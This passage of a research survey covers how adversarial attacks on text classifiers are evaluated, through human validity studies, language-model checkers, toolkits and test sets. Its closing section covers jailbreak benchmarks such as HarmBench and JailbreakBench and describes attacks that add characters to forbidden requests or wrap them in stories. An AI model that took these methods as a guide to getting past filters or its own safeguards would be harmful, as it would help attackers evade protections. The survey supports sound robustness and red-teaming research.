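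Dyrmishi and colleagues tried to spread their sample evenly from lightly altered texts to texts with 40% of the words changed, a mix that an attack would not normally produce. Readers were more suspicious of texts with a larger share of words changed, so a more typical sample would give a different figure for suspicion. The study found no such link between the share of words changed and the labels, so the 71.86% figure for labels is less sensitive to the sampling, though it still applies only to short English reviews.

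### When people write the attacks

Readers might reject these texts because the algorithms are clumsy, or because swapping single words is a poor way to fool a model without changing the meaning. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, tested this by getting people to write the attacks. They trained 43 workers from Mechanical Turk on three tasks before the one they analysed:

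1. Write a film review with a given sentiment.
2. Write a film review that the classifier gets wrong.
3. Change single words in an existing IMDB review until the classifier gets it wrong, with no other rules.
4. Do the same, but preserve the meaning and the grammar.

In the last two tasks, the workers could see which words mattered most to the classifier, a RoBERTa model, and how each change affected its confidence. They fooled it on 86% of the reviews in the third task and 49% in the fourth. A separate group then rated the sentiment and naturalness of the texts from the fourth task, along with texts that four algorithms had made from the same 170 reviews.

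| Attacker | Success rate | Successes that kept the sentiment | Average queries | Texts with more grammar errors than the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 11 | 34.7% |
| FGA | 38.2% | 86% | 3,558 | 37.1% |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 515 | 56.5% |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 293 | 92.4% |
| PSO | 100% | 82% | 140,956 | 22.4% |

The workers changed the sentiment in about four of every ten successful attacks, despite the instruction to preserve it. One likely reason is that they got immediate feedback on the classifier's confidence but none on the meaning. Among successful texts that kept their sentiment, the workers' texts did not differ significantly in naturalness from any algorithm's. But the workers produced fewer than 50 such texts, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

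People needed far fewer queries, but their count excludes the queries used to work out which words mattered, while TextFooler's includes them. A follow-up study, *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin, 2022), covered the texts that kept their sentiment. In those texts, people chose substitute words that were more common than the algorithms' choices.

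People under the same restriction did no better than the algorithms, which suggests that clumsy algorithms are not the whole problem. But people can't try thousands of versions of a review, and these workers could not rephrase anything longer than a word. The study therefore can't show how well people would do with more time or freedom.

### Correcting a success rate for misread texts

Suppose an attack has a success rate of 80%, and readers give 28% of its texts a different label from the original. If those texts no longer count as successes, the rate becomes

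0.80 × (1 − 0.28) = 0.576

or about 58%. For a model with 90% clean accuracy, accuracy under attack rises from 18% to 38%.

This assumes that the misread share applies equally to the successful attacks. The 28% from Dyrmishi and colleagues meets that condition for their own attacks and datasets, because they showed readers only successful attacks. A share measured on all attacked texts would usually be too low, because changing a review's sentiment is an easy way to change its predicted label. In the study by Mozes and colleagues, FGA kept the sentiment in 98% of its failures but only 86% of its successes, and human attackers kept it in 90% of their failures and 58% of their successes.

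Some of the 28% also comes from ordinary disagreement with the dataset's labels. Let v be the share of attacked texts that really kept their sentiment. A reader gives the original label either when the text kept its sentiment and the reader is right, or when the text lost it and the reader is wrong. If readers are wrong as often as they were on the originals,

0.7186 = v × 0.8878 + (1 − v) × 0.1122

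This gives v ≈ 0.78, and the corrected success rate becomes 63% instead of 58%.

The correction can also change a ranking. Multiplying the first two columns of the table above gives 92% for TextFooler, 82% for PSO, 35% for BAE, 33% for FGA and 28% for people, who drop from third place to last. These figures may understate what the algorithms could do, because each one stopped at the first text that fooled the model. With a constraint that matched readers' judgement, an algorithm could have rejected that text and kept searching.

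### Why other checks found smaller drops

*A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* includes a human evaluation of 100 attacked texts per dataset and their originals. Readers' accuracy fell from 92% to 90% on IMDB and from 90% to 81% on AG News. *Q-FAKER* (2025), a more recent attack paper, includes a similarly small evaluation, in which four evaluators were right on 84% of originals and 82% of attacked texts.

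Text length probably explains much of the difference from the 17-point drop in the larger study. The geometry paper's IMDB reviews averaged 258 words, and the attack replaced about 3% of those words, which left most of each reviewer's opinions untouched. In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had ten volunteers label texts from five attacks. For four of the five, the volunteers were 19 to 23 points more accurate on IMDB reviews than on the much shorter MR sentences.

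How much an attack lowers readers' accuracy also depends on the task. In *AdvExpander* (2020), TextFooler lowered it from 88% to 84% on IMDB, but from 85% to 71.5% on QQP, where readers decide whether two questions mean the same thing. One of its swaps changed "mechanical engineer" to "mechanised engineer", which could easily change whether two questions match.

The geometry paper also used the majority label of five readers, while Dyrmishi and colleagues counted individual answers. If readers made mistakes independently, taking a majority of five would raise 88.78% to 99% and 71.86% to 86%, narrowing the drop from 17 points to 13. With 100 originals and 100 attacked texts, the margin of error on a two-point drop is also large, at roughly eight points.

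A drop in readers' accuracy also depends on how well they do on the originals. *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2020), which introduced CLARE, reports that readers gave the correct label to 68% of its attacked AG News texts, just three points below the 71% they managed on the originals. Accuracy on the originals was low partly because categories such as business and technology overlap.

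Checks by an attack's own authors are not always too favourable. Jin and colleagues had two judges label 100 MR sentences before and after TextFooler's changes, and the labels matched 92% of the time. The two independent studies found that 86% and 93% of TextFooler's texts kept their label. For BAE, however, the picture changed completely:

| Study | Correct label, BAE | Correct label, TextFooler |
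|---|---|---|
| Garg and Ramakrishnan, three datasets | 84–85% | 79–83% |
| Mozes and colleagues, IMDB | 82% | 93% |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues, short reviews | 55% | 86% |

BAE's inventors put it ahead of TextFooler, and both independent studies put it behind.

#### How the question is worded

All these figures come from asking readers for a label. In *BERT is Robust!*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) asked Mechanical Turk workers the more demanding question of whether a word swap preserved the meaning. The workers saw the changed word highlighted within a few words of context. Their average rating was above "somewhat agree" for 24% of TextFooler's swaps and 3% of BAE's.

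Most attacks change several words, and Hauser and colleagues counted an attack as valid only if every swap was acceptable. If three swaps each have an independent 24% chance of being acceptable, all three will be acceptable only 1.4% of the time. Using the actual numbers of changes, they estimated that 96% to 99% of the successful attacks by four methods were invalid. TextFooler did best, with about 4% valid.

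Two of the paper's four authors, Meng and Wattenhofer, had also written the geometry paper, which concluded that its changes were hard for people to recognise. The later paper did not test that attack, but it suggests that such evaluations can be too generous because people comparing two long documents that differ by a few words may not bother with the details. The geometry paper has some evidence of this. Its workers also rated pairs of identical texts for similarity, and gave them an average of 4.96 out of 5 on AG News but only 4.13 on the longer IMDB reviews.

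The 4% and 86% figures for TextFooler can both be right, because a word swap may spoil a phrase without changing whether the review is favourable. For a sentiment benchmark, the label is the more relevant test, but someone trying to get a particular message past a filter must also preserve the rest of the meaning.

### Language models as checkers

Human checks are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models instead. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, compared ChatGPT's ratings of attacked news titles with those of three English teachers. Both rated the BAE attack best at preserving meaning, but ChatGPT was more lenient, giving BAE 3.71 out of 5 and PWWS 2.49, while the teachers gave them 3.02 and 1.85. A benchmark that accepted texts above a fixed score would therefore accept more of them if it used ChatGPT's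 ratings. Chiang and Lee recommended using models alongside people.

Newer models can agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a model and two people judged whether attacked texts kept their meaning. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the model scored 0.68 with one person and 0.64 with the other, and the two people scored 0.63 with each other. Crowd workers may be a worse choice than a model, since *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that they agreed with the human coders less than language models did on text-coding tasks from published research.

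Model checkers can still be too lenient or too strict. The checker in *SECA* (2025) accepted every text that the human annotators accepted, but an annotator had rejected 23% to 32% of the texts it accepted. The two model judges in *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) caught at least 90% of reversed opinions and garbled texts, but rejected half of the edited restaurant reviews that were correct by human labels. This was partly because the judges also considered fluency and changes of meaning that those labels did not cover.

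Adversarial texts may also fool the checker. In *LBA*, GPT-4o's labels matched the original ones on 61% to 66% of attacked MR sentences, close to the volunteers' 63% to 70%, although the two sets of texts came from different query budgets. But the attacks in the same paper also fooled a version of GPT-4o on 72% of MR sentences. If a checker makes the same mistake as the victim model, it will mark the text's label as changed and reject a valid attack, making the victim model look more robust than it is.

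*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) points out that if a model used to check texts follows the intended label more faithfully than people do, it won't reveal where people disagree with that label. A human check of adversarial texts is supposed to find those disagreements.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reasonably proposes that a model should replace human annotators only if it agrees with a group of them at least as well as a member left out of the group does. A benchmark would need to repeat the test for each new kind of attack, since a model that judges synonym swaps well may misjudge paraphrases or misspellings.

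## Shared toolkits and test sets

Researchers have tried to standardise this field in two main ways. Some have published toolkits with ready-made code for running attacks, and others have published shared collections of texts or models to test on. Each project settles some of the choices that make published results hard to compare and leaves the rest to its users.

### What the toolkits standardise

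Morris and colleagues released TextAttack in 2020 with 16 attacks, and its documentation now lists 24. The toolkit also supplies trained victim models, 82 as of October 2020. They cover all nine tasks of GLUE, a widely used collection of language-understanding tests that includes SST-2 and MNLI. If two teams download the same model, they attack the same network, which would remove one possible reason why TextFooler's results against BERT differed so much between two comparisons of defences.

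Even so, TextAttack's developers advise against comparing its ready-made attacks directly, because each keeps the constraints of its original paper. For example, the BERT-Attack version checks sentence similarity and limits the number of words changed, while the documentation's overview lists no constraints for PWWS or PSO. A higher success rate may therefore reflect only a larger search space.

TextAttack lets users specify all four parts of an attack separately in one command, so they can easily run different searches under the same constraints, but it doesn't set a standard combination. Morris and colleagues recommend basing thresholds on human ratings, yet TextAttack's ready-made attacks keep their original thresholds. Some of these attacks also differ from the published attacks of the same name. For example, the Seq2Sick paper describes a white-box attack, but TextAttack's version is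 black-box.

Zeng, Qi and colleagues (2020) introduced a second toolkit, OpenAttack, partly because they thought TextAttack's four-part structure did not suit attacks that rewrite whole sentences. OpenAttack has 15 attacks and works in English and Chinese. It standardises how attacks are scored but leaves their design open. For every attack it can report the success rate, five measures of the quality of the altered texts, the number of queries and the running time.

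Zeng and colleagues ran all 15 attacks on one BERT model trained on SST-2. These are the results for six that swap words:

| Attack | Success rate | Words changed | Sentence similarity | Average queries | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 90% | 11% | 0.87 | 131 | 5.8 |
| BERT-Attack | 87% | 31% | 0.86 | 52 | 2.4 |
| PSO | 82% | 14% | 0.89 | 178 | 102.4 |
| PWWS | 78% | 20% | 0.84 | 125 | 5.3 |
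| BAE | 77% | 68% | 0.82 | 103 | 3.0 |
| GeneticAttack | 36% | 11% | 0.88 | 242 | 54.1 |

All the attacks were run on the same dataset and victim model, but their constraints differed. BAE and PWWS had almost the same success rate, although BAE changed more than three times as many words. GeneticAttack had by far the lowest success rate, but its search did slightly better than TextFooler's when Morris and colleagues gave both the same constraints. The extra columns help readers notice such differences but can't correct for them.

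#### One attack in two toolkits

Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *TCAB*, ran TextBugger from both toolkits against BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, with at most 500 queries per text. These are the success rates across the three models:

| Dataset | OpenAttack's TextBugger | TextAttack's TextBugger |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 79% | 57% |
| Tweets on climate change | 81% | 74% |
| Wikipedia comments | 74% | 65% |
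| Civil Comments (news sites) | 97% | 95% |
| Hatebase | 54% | 56% |
| SST-2 | 65% | 68% |

The 22-point gap on IMDB may partly come from the choice of texts, since the published counts imply about 42,000 attempts with OpenAttack's version and 14,000 with TextAttack's. On the Wikipedia comments, the gap is still nine points even though the numbers of attempts are about equal. OpenAttack's version changes both words and characters, while TextAttack's documentation lists only character changes for its version, so the two are not really the same attack.

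Results can also differ within one toolkit. OpenAttack's TextBugger succeeded on 25% of SST-2 texts for Zeng and colleagues and on 65% for Asthana and colleagues. The rates for VIPER, which replaces letters with look-alikes, were 27% and 63%, while those for GeneticAttack and HotFlip differed by no more than five points. The teams attacked different models and may have used different settings or versions of the toolkit. A paper therefore has to give the toolkit's version and settings, as well as the attack's name, to make a result repeatable.

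#### Maintenance

TextAttack is active again after a quiet period. In April 2025, the software index Ecosyste.ms dated the last change to TextAttack's code to July 2024, but the developers released version 0.3.11 in August 2026. The documentation now includes attacks from 2021 and 2023, such as Bad Characters and LEAP, a variant of particle swarm search. OpenAttack seems to have stalled. Its last recorded change was in July 2023, and RepositoryStats' *thunlp / OpenAttack* page showed no newer one in March 2025.

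### A fixed set of attacked texts

A static test set standardises more than a toolkit does because it fixes the altered texts themselves. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) presents one called AdvGLUE, built from five GLUE tasks: sentiment analysis (SST-2), duplicate-question detection (QQP) and three kinds of inference. Its 14 attack methods include word swaps, misspellings, paraphrases and irrelevant additions, along with four sources of examples written by people or produced from templates that people designed.

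Most of the automatic attacks went through four steps:

1. The team attacked three models with GLUE's public development data: BERT, RoBERTa and a combination of several RoBERTa models.
2. They kept an altered text only if it fooled all three.
3. They discarded word-level attacks that had changed more than 15% of the words, and kept the sentence-level attacks most similar to their originals.
4. Five trained crowdworkers labelled each remaining text. It stayed in if at least four agreed and their label matched the original one.

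Filtering removed an average of 86% of the successful attacks on SST-2 and 96% on QQP. TextFooler's success rate on MNLI fell from 61.5% to 1.6%. TextBugger had the highest success rate after filtering, at 8.9%, probably because a misspelling rarely changes what a sentence means.

Wang and colleagues' own breakdown doesn't support their summary that around 90% of the attacks changed the meaning or misled the annotators. The automatic steps removed about 60% to 80% of the texts before any worker saw them. Of the rest, 30% to 40% failed because the workers disagreed and 20% to 30% because the label had changed. So if the automatic steps remove 70 texts out of 100, the workers see 30 and reject about 18. Failing step 2 doesn't make a text invalid, because one that fools BERT but not RoBERTa is still a valid attack on BERT.

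The final test set has 4,978 examples. Wang and colleagues keep it hidden, so developers have to upload their models to a server that runs the test. These were the first results:

| Model | Average on GLUE | Average on AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.8 | 33.7 |
| ELECTRA | 93.2 | 41.7 |
| RoBERTa | 91.4 | 50.2 |
| T5 | 90.4 | 56.8 |
| ALBERT | 91.9 | 59.2 |
| DeBERTa | 92.7 | 60.9 |

Apart from BERT, the models have similar GLUE scores, but their AdvGLUE scores differ clearly. Defences helped little. FreeLB raised RoBERTa's average from 50.2 to 50.5, with a gain of 17 points on one inference task and a loss of 19 on part of another. SMART, another training method, raised RoBERTa's average by 3.5 points but lowered BERT's by 3.4.

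The averages also mix two kinds of difficulty. About 15% of the test examples come from human-designed sources such as ANLI, for which people wrote new inference problems that models tended to get wrong. DeBERTa scored 75% on the misspelled texts and 23% on ANLI. Because ANLI problems are not altered versions of easier texts, a wrong answer may reflect weak reasoning rather than sensitivity to a harmless change.

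### Why a static test set measures transfer

Suppose an attack starts with 1,000 reviews that model A classifies correctly, and finds altered versions of 800 that fool it. Each search stopped at a text that A got wrong. Another team then tests model B on the 800 altered texts. B gets 300 wrong, so its accuracy is 62.5%.

That score measures transfer, or how often B shares A's mistakes, but not how B would do against an attack aimed at B. The search rejected many altered texts because they did not fool A, and some of them might fool B. An attacker who targets B could try the 800 existing texts first and then keep searching wherever they fail. B's accuracy on those reviews under this direct attack can only be the same or lower, so the static score is an upper limit. The difference can be large, as Raina and colleagues found with their DDi-AT model.

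AdvGLUE selects texts that fool three models, which makes them more likely to fool a fourth. But this selection also puts models similar to those three at a disadvantage. BERT scored 33% on the sentiment task, where guessing would give about 50%. A model can score that far below chance if very similar models have already misclassified the test texts. This bias can't explain the whole ranking, though, since ELECTRA was not among the three and still scored below RoBERTa.

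AdvGLUE's altered texts become less informative as models change. A new model may score well because it resists attacks better, because it makes different mistakes from BERT and RoBERTa, or because it has learned from the published examples. Hiding the test set prevents models from memorising its altered texts, but the originals come from public GLUE data, and AdvGLUE's development set is public too. Annotators also disagree over the labels. Wang and colleagues found that a single annotator's labels matched the majority's on only 85% to 92% of the examples, depending on the task, so a small lead above that level may mean little.

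A team can refresh a static test set by attacking newer models, but scores on the new set are not comparable with scores on the old one. AdvGLUE++ extends AdvGLUE in this way, adding examples aimed at newer language models. The 2025 survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* still lists both versions among the main tests of resistance to attack.

*Decomposed Trust* (2025) uses AdvGLUE++ to test compressed language models on SST-2, QQP and MNLI. It reports how much accuracy falls from GLUE's unaltered texts to the attacked ones. The attacked texts were not made for these compressed models, so the result again measures transfer. A poor model can also look more robust than it is by this measure, because it has fewer correct answers to lose.

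### Collections for detecting attacks

Asthana and colleagues built TCAB to train and test systems that recognise an attacked text and identify the attack that produced it. They reason that many attackers will use whatever public tool is most convenient, so traces of the tool could help a website find out who is behind a campaign.

TCAB contains 1,504,607 successful attacks on three classifiers, each trained on six datasets, three for sentiment and three for abusive comments. In the abuse datasets, Asthana and colleagues attacked only toxic texts that the classifier had flagged, since few attackers want a harmless comment blocked. The attacks come from twelve methods, counting the two versions of TextBugger separately. All altered versions of an original text are in the same split, so a detector can't score well by memorising originals from its training data.

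The baseline detector distinguished attacked texts from unaltered ones with 91.7% accuracy and identified the attack correctly 66.7% of the time. Some attacks are much more common than others in the data. DeepWordBug, which introduces typing errors, contributed about 212,000 texts, while a fast version of GeneticAttack contributed about 42,000. A detection rate over the pooled texts would therefore depend heavily on how well the detector recognises typing errors.

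Crowdworkers checked 5,581 of the altered texts. By their ratings, about 81% of the abusive comments kept their label, but only about half of the sentiment texts did. In one sentiment text, an attack changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic". The check was fairly strict, because a neutral rating did not count as preserving a positive or negative label. A changed label matters less for detection, since someone has still tampered with the text. But using TCAB's sentiment texts to measure robustness would penalise models for many correct answers.

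In *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors*, Colombo, Picot and colleagues (2023) introduced a smaller collection called STAKEOUT. It uses nine attacks on BERT and RoBERTa classifiers for SST-2, IMDB and AG News. They made it partly so that other teams would not have to run the attacks, some of which need hundreds of queries per text. Eight of the attacks come ready-made from TextAttack. The ninth is Morris and colleagues' version of TextFooler with stricter constraints, so the collection includes TextFooler's search method under two sets of constraints. Colombo and colleagues tried other attacks but left them out because they were too weak or crashed.

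Colombo and colleagues used STAKEOUT to test their own detector, LAROUSSE, which measures how typical a text's internal representation is among those of training texts with the same predicted label. LAROUSSE did better than earlier detectors. It has no gradient for an attacker to follow, which they present as a security advantage. STAKEOUT can't test that claim, because its attacks target only the classifier. A real attacker who knew about the detector would try to fool both.

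### Choosing tasks that attackers care about

All these projects except TCAB rely mainly on sentiment, news topics and inference. In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) surveyed the tasks in earlier attack papers and found that most had nothing to do with security, though the papers often presented their results as security problems. They collected ten datasets for five security tasks: detecting misinformation, disinformation, toxic language, spam and leaks of sensitive information. Their collection, Advbench, is unrelated to the AdvBench set of harmful requests for language models.

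Chen and colleagues also assumed a different attacker, one who sees only whether the filter accepts or blocks a text, wants to use few queries, and doesn't care whether the changes are visible as long as the message gets through. They wrote ROCKET to imitate such attackers. It inserts spaces and stray characters, misspells words and adds distracting words. In their comparison of attacks on a crude sentence about a toaster, PWWS replaced "toaster" with "wassailer", while the real-world attack put a space inside the swear word and added "peace peace peace" at the end.

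These are the success rates against BERT on six of the datasets:

| Dataset | What the filter looks for | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | ROCKET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin | spam | 0.2% | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| Enron | spam | 0.1% | 1.4% | 6.5% |
| LUN | unreliable news | 0.4% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| CGFake | computer-written reviews | 18.2% | 94.6% | 97.2% |
| HSOL | hateful or offensive tweets | 10.4% | 56.8% | 72.4% |
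| EDENCE | sensitive information | 23.9% | 90.3% | 84.5% |

TextFooler's rates are far below the 90% it reached on SST-2 in OpenAttack's test, but the task is different and TextFooler no longer receives the confidence scores it needs to rank words. Running it on the spam data with those scores would show how much each change contributed to the drop.

ROCKET had the highest success rate on four of the ten datasets and BERT-Attack on five. But BERT-Attack usually needed many more queries and often destroyed the message. People rated how well the toxic texts preserved the attacker's meaning on a scale from 0 to 2, and gave BERT-Attack's 0.35 and ROCKET's 1.98. If only messages that get through intact count as successes, ROCKET's lead on toxic language is much larger than the success rates show.

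Advbench is closer to attackers' real aims than film reviews are, but its labels need as much scrutiny as its attacks, because a security-related dataset isn't always a realistic test. In one of its misinformation datasets, a classifier must separate ordinary news from articles on websites that openly describe themselves as satire. One of its disinformation datasets labels reviews by whether Amazon recorded them as verified, although an unverified review may be honest.

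### Testing a model on several kinds of change

Much of the same team followed up with *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023). Attack papers typically compare attacks by how often they succeed, while someone about to deploy a model wants to know what kinds of change it can handle. The team therefore designed a framework, implemented in a toolkit called RobTest, that tests one model on eight kinds of change: typing errors, look-alike characters, sound-alike spellings, synonyms, substitutes that fit the context, changed word endings, changed sentence structure and distracting additions.

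RobTest can choose which words to change by fixed rules that don't use the model, or by how much each word affects the model's confidence. It can also use gradients, but the team found no advantage in doing so. For each original text, it generates at least 100 altered versions at each degree of change and reports two measures. The average measure is the share of versions that the model classifies correctly. The worst-case measure is the share of originals for which the model classifies every version correctly.

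These are the results for RoBERTa on SST-2 with typing errors:

| Choice of words and measure | Unaltered | Degree 0.05 | Degree 0.1 | Degree 0.2 | Degree 0.3 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, average | 95.3 | 90.1 | 84.5 | 73.5 | 65.5 | 82.7 |
| Fixed rules, worst case | 95.3 | 35.5 | 13.5 | 2.1 | 0.4 | 21.4 |
| By confidence, average | 95.3 | 71.7 | 60.0 | 54.6 | 53.9 | 63.8 |
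| By confidence, worst case | 95.3 | 66.3 | 45.0 | 29.7 | 18.8 | 49.8 |

The final score for one model, dataset and kind of error ranges from 21.4 to 82.7, depending on which row a reader chooses. The worst-case measure is very demanding, since a model that classified each version correctly with an independent probability of 99% would get all 100 right only 37% of the time. The score therefore also depends on the number of versions, so "at least 100" is not precise enough for a benchmark.

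The confidence scores make the average attack stronger but the worst case weaker. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because the attack then changes only the most important words, which leaves fewer versions to choose from.

They also replaced the usual similarity threshold with a weighted score. When they had people check attacks of three kinds, only 20% to 32% of the altered texts were valid. Lightly altered texts were usually more likely to be valid, and the degree of change predicted validity better than sentence similarity, grammar errors or fluency did. The final score therefore gives light changes more weight. It starts with the heaviest degree of change and updates the score at each lighter one:

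V_t = β × V_(t−1) + (1 − β) × θ_t

θ_t is the model's score at one degree of change, V_t is the running total, and β is 0.5 in their tests. The lightest change then gets half of the weight, the next a quarter and so on. For the second row of the table, half of 35.5, a quarter of 13.5 and an eighth of 2.1 already add up to 21.4.

Users may choose another β to suit the risks of their task. According to the paper, a smaller β gives more weight to heavily altered texts, but in its formula a smaller β gives more weight to the newest and lightest degree of alteration. A team that followed the text would therefore adjust the score in the opposite direction from a team that followed the formula.

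### What image researchers have standardised

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, set up a public leaderboard for defended image classifiers, which had more than 120 entries by 2021. It specifies exactly what the attacker can see and do. In one of its main tests, on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset, the attacker has full access to the model and may make any change δ that satisfies

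‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255

The left side is the largest change to any colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Computers usually store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so each can change by at most 8. Croce and colleagues took this limit from earlier researchers, who chose it so that the correct label should stay the same.

The standard test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in turn. Each tries only the images on which the earlier ones failed, so a model gets credit for an image only if it withstands all four. AutoAttack needs no tuning, and the organisers run it themselves rather than rely on the defence's inventors. They exclude models that lack useful gradients, make random choices while classifying, or solve an optimisation problem while classifying, because these features often make standard attacks fail without making the model more robust.

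Defences can be tailored to a fixed test, so the leaderboard also accepts adaptive attacks and shows the lowest accuracy anyone has found. AutoAttack warns users if its black-box attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the white-box attacks have finished, since that suggests the white-box attacks were not working properly. One such defence was originally reported to have 52.4% accuracy under attack. AutoAttack lowered it to 18.5%, and repeating the black-box attack from 30 random starting points lowered it to 7.4%.

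Most of this organisation would work for text. A leaderboard could require downloadable models, run several word and character attacks, and count a text as safe only if every attack on it failed. It could also warn readers when an attack that uses only predicted labels succeeds after attacks that use confidence scores have failed. Such a warning might have exposed some of the miscalibrated models that looked robust to TextFooler. Croce and colleagues name language processing as a possible extension.

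The limit on changes is much harder to transfer, because text has no single measure of a small enough change. A text benchmark would have to specify a source of substitutes and several thresholds, and have human readers check them. AutoAttack's white-box attacks also adjust images in small steps, and words can't be changed that way. The ban on random choices would exclude SAFER and RanMASK, so a text leaderboard would need another way to test randomised defences.

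A single limit has drawbacks for images too. *Auto-ART* (2026) criticises tests that use only one measure of distance, because real attackers combine different kinds of change. Its testing tool reports the worst result across several measures. Croce and colleagues warn that a high rank on their leaderboard doesn't guarantee safety in real use.

### Fixed and free elements

| Project | What it fixes | What it leaves free |
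|---|---|---|
| TextAttack | attack code and downloadable victim models | dataset, constraints, query budget and choice of victim model |
| OpenAttack | attack code, some victim models and eight evaluation measures | dataset, constraints, query budget and the design of each attack |
| AdvGLUE | tasks, altered texts, human-checked labels and a hidden test | training of the tested model, and attacks aimed directly at it |
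| TCAB | six datasets, three types of classifier, altered texts and a limit of 500 queries | common constraints across attacks, and human checks for most texts |
| STAKEOUT | three datasets, two types of classifier and nine attacks | common constraints across attacks, and attacks on the detector |
| Advbench | ten security datasets, with label-only access in its own tests | victim model, query budget and how to check that the message survives |
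| RobTest | eight kinds of change, two measures and a weighting formula | dataset, exact number of altered versions, β and which score to quote |
| RobustBench (images) | datasets, size of changes, attacker's access, attacks and permitted types of model | training data, model size and additional adaptive attacks |

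## Benchmarks for attacks on large language models

In a jailbreak, the attacker wants the model to answer a request that its developer trained it to refuse. Unlike a film review, a forbidden request has no correct label to check the output against, so a person, a rule or another language model has to judge whether the attack worked.

Most of the constraints on word-swap attacks also don't apply to jailbreaks. A jailbreak prompt doesn't have to resemble the original request or read naturally, since the attacker cares only about the answer. GCG adds characters to the request, while other attacks rewrite it or set it in a story. With no similarity threshold to agree on, a benchmark has to standardise the requests, the models, the judge and the attacker's effort.

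Early papers counted an attack as successful if the model's answer did not begin with a phrase from a list of refusals. Mu (2026) points out in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that an answer can pass this test and still contain nothing useful. Most researchers now use a language model as the judge, but they disagree on what counts as success. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) describe three standards from published work in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*: the model doesn't refuse, it makes a real attempt to respond, or its answer fulfils the harmful purpose. A vague but agreeable reply meets the first standard but not the third.

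The scoring rule can change an attack's reported success rate considerably. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, list one attack's results under two rules. Against Llama 3 8B, the attack succeeded 90% of the time when only the opening of the answer counted, and 74% when a GPT model judged the answer. The gap was 14 to 17 percentage points on all four open models.

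### What four benchmarks fix

In 2023, Zou and others released AdvBench, a list of harmful requests, each paired with the opening of a compliant reply that an attack can try to make the model produce. It is unrelated to Advbench, the 2022 collection of security datasets for classifiers.

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found nine different test setups in ten earlier papers, and showed that changing the length of the model's answers could move success rates by up to 30% when answers were judged against a list of phrases. Their benchmark, *HarmBench*, therefore fixes the length at 512 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model always chooses its most likely next token, so repeating a test should give the same answer. HarmBench sets aside 100 requests for tuning and does not allow attacks or defences to be tuned on the other 410.

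They also trained their own judge. To test how easily judges could be fooled, they used answers that refuse at first and then comply, harmless paragraphs, and answers to a different harmful request. Many judges from earlier papers did badly on these cases.

*JailbreakBench* (2024) compares six candidate judges with the majority label of three experts on 300 answers. Its chosen judge is Llama 3 70B, which did about as well as GPT-4 and can be downloaded by anyone. Researchers who submit an attack or defence may not use that judge in their method, because they could then tailor the method to the judge's mistakes.

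StrongREJECT, which Souly and others published in 2024, addresses the problem of answers that comply but don't help. Its judge scores refusals as 0. It rates other answers on how specific and convincing they are, and combines the two ratings into a score between 0 and 1.

| Benchmark | Requests | Models | Judge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 harmful | left to the user | left to the user | usually the share of attacks that succeed |
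| HarmBench | 510 harmful, 110 of them with an image | 33 models and defences in the first comparison | a trained version of Llama 2 13B, with a separate test for copyrighted text | success or failure |
| JailbreakBench | 100 harmful and 100 harmless | four in the first comparison | Llama 3 70B with fixed instructions | success or failure |
| StrongREJECT | 313 harmful, or 60 in a short version | left to the user | a language model with scoring instructions, or a small trained model | 0 to 1 |

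The name StrongREJECT refers to two different judges, so researchers have to state which one they used. They also often convert its score back into success or failure by choosing a threshold, such as 0.5.

### Sharing a dataset without sharing a test

Alotaibi and Ahmed write in their June 2026 survey that research on text "benefits from standardized benchmarks", and name AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench. They found no equivalent single benchmark for attacks on image classifiers. The survey covers fifty papers, mainly on attacks and defences that use diffusion models, which generate text or images by removing noise step by step. Nine of the papers used AdvBench, three HarmBench and two JailbreakBench.

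This is more overlap than the early reviews of classifier attacks found, but the survey's other findings weaken the claim that text research has a standard. The fifty papers measure success with keywords, trained classifiers or language-model judges, and Alotaibi and Ahmed warn that a success rate can be high under one definition and much lower under another. They could not extract a success rate from one of the four papers on diffusion attacks against text models, and the other three each report results in a different form.

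Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026; first posted in March 2025) argue in *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that noise and bias enter at all three stages of a safety evaluation: choosing the requests, running the attack, and generating and judging the answers.

Common sets of requests have only 100 to 500 entries, and many papers use just part of one. Beyer and colleagues cite tests with 40, 50, 100 and 159 requests, often with little or no explanation of how the researchers picked them. Two papers can therefore both report results "on HarmBench" without sharing any requests. Reported dataset sizes also differ. Alotaibi and Ahmed say AdvBench has 5,000 pairs, while Beyer and colleagues count 520.

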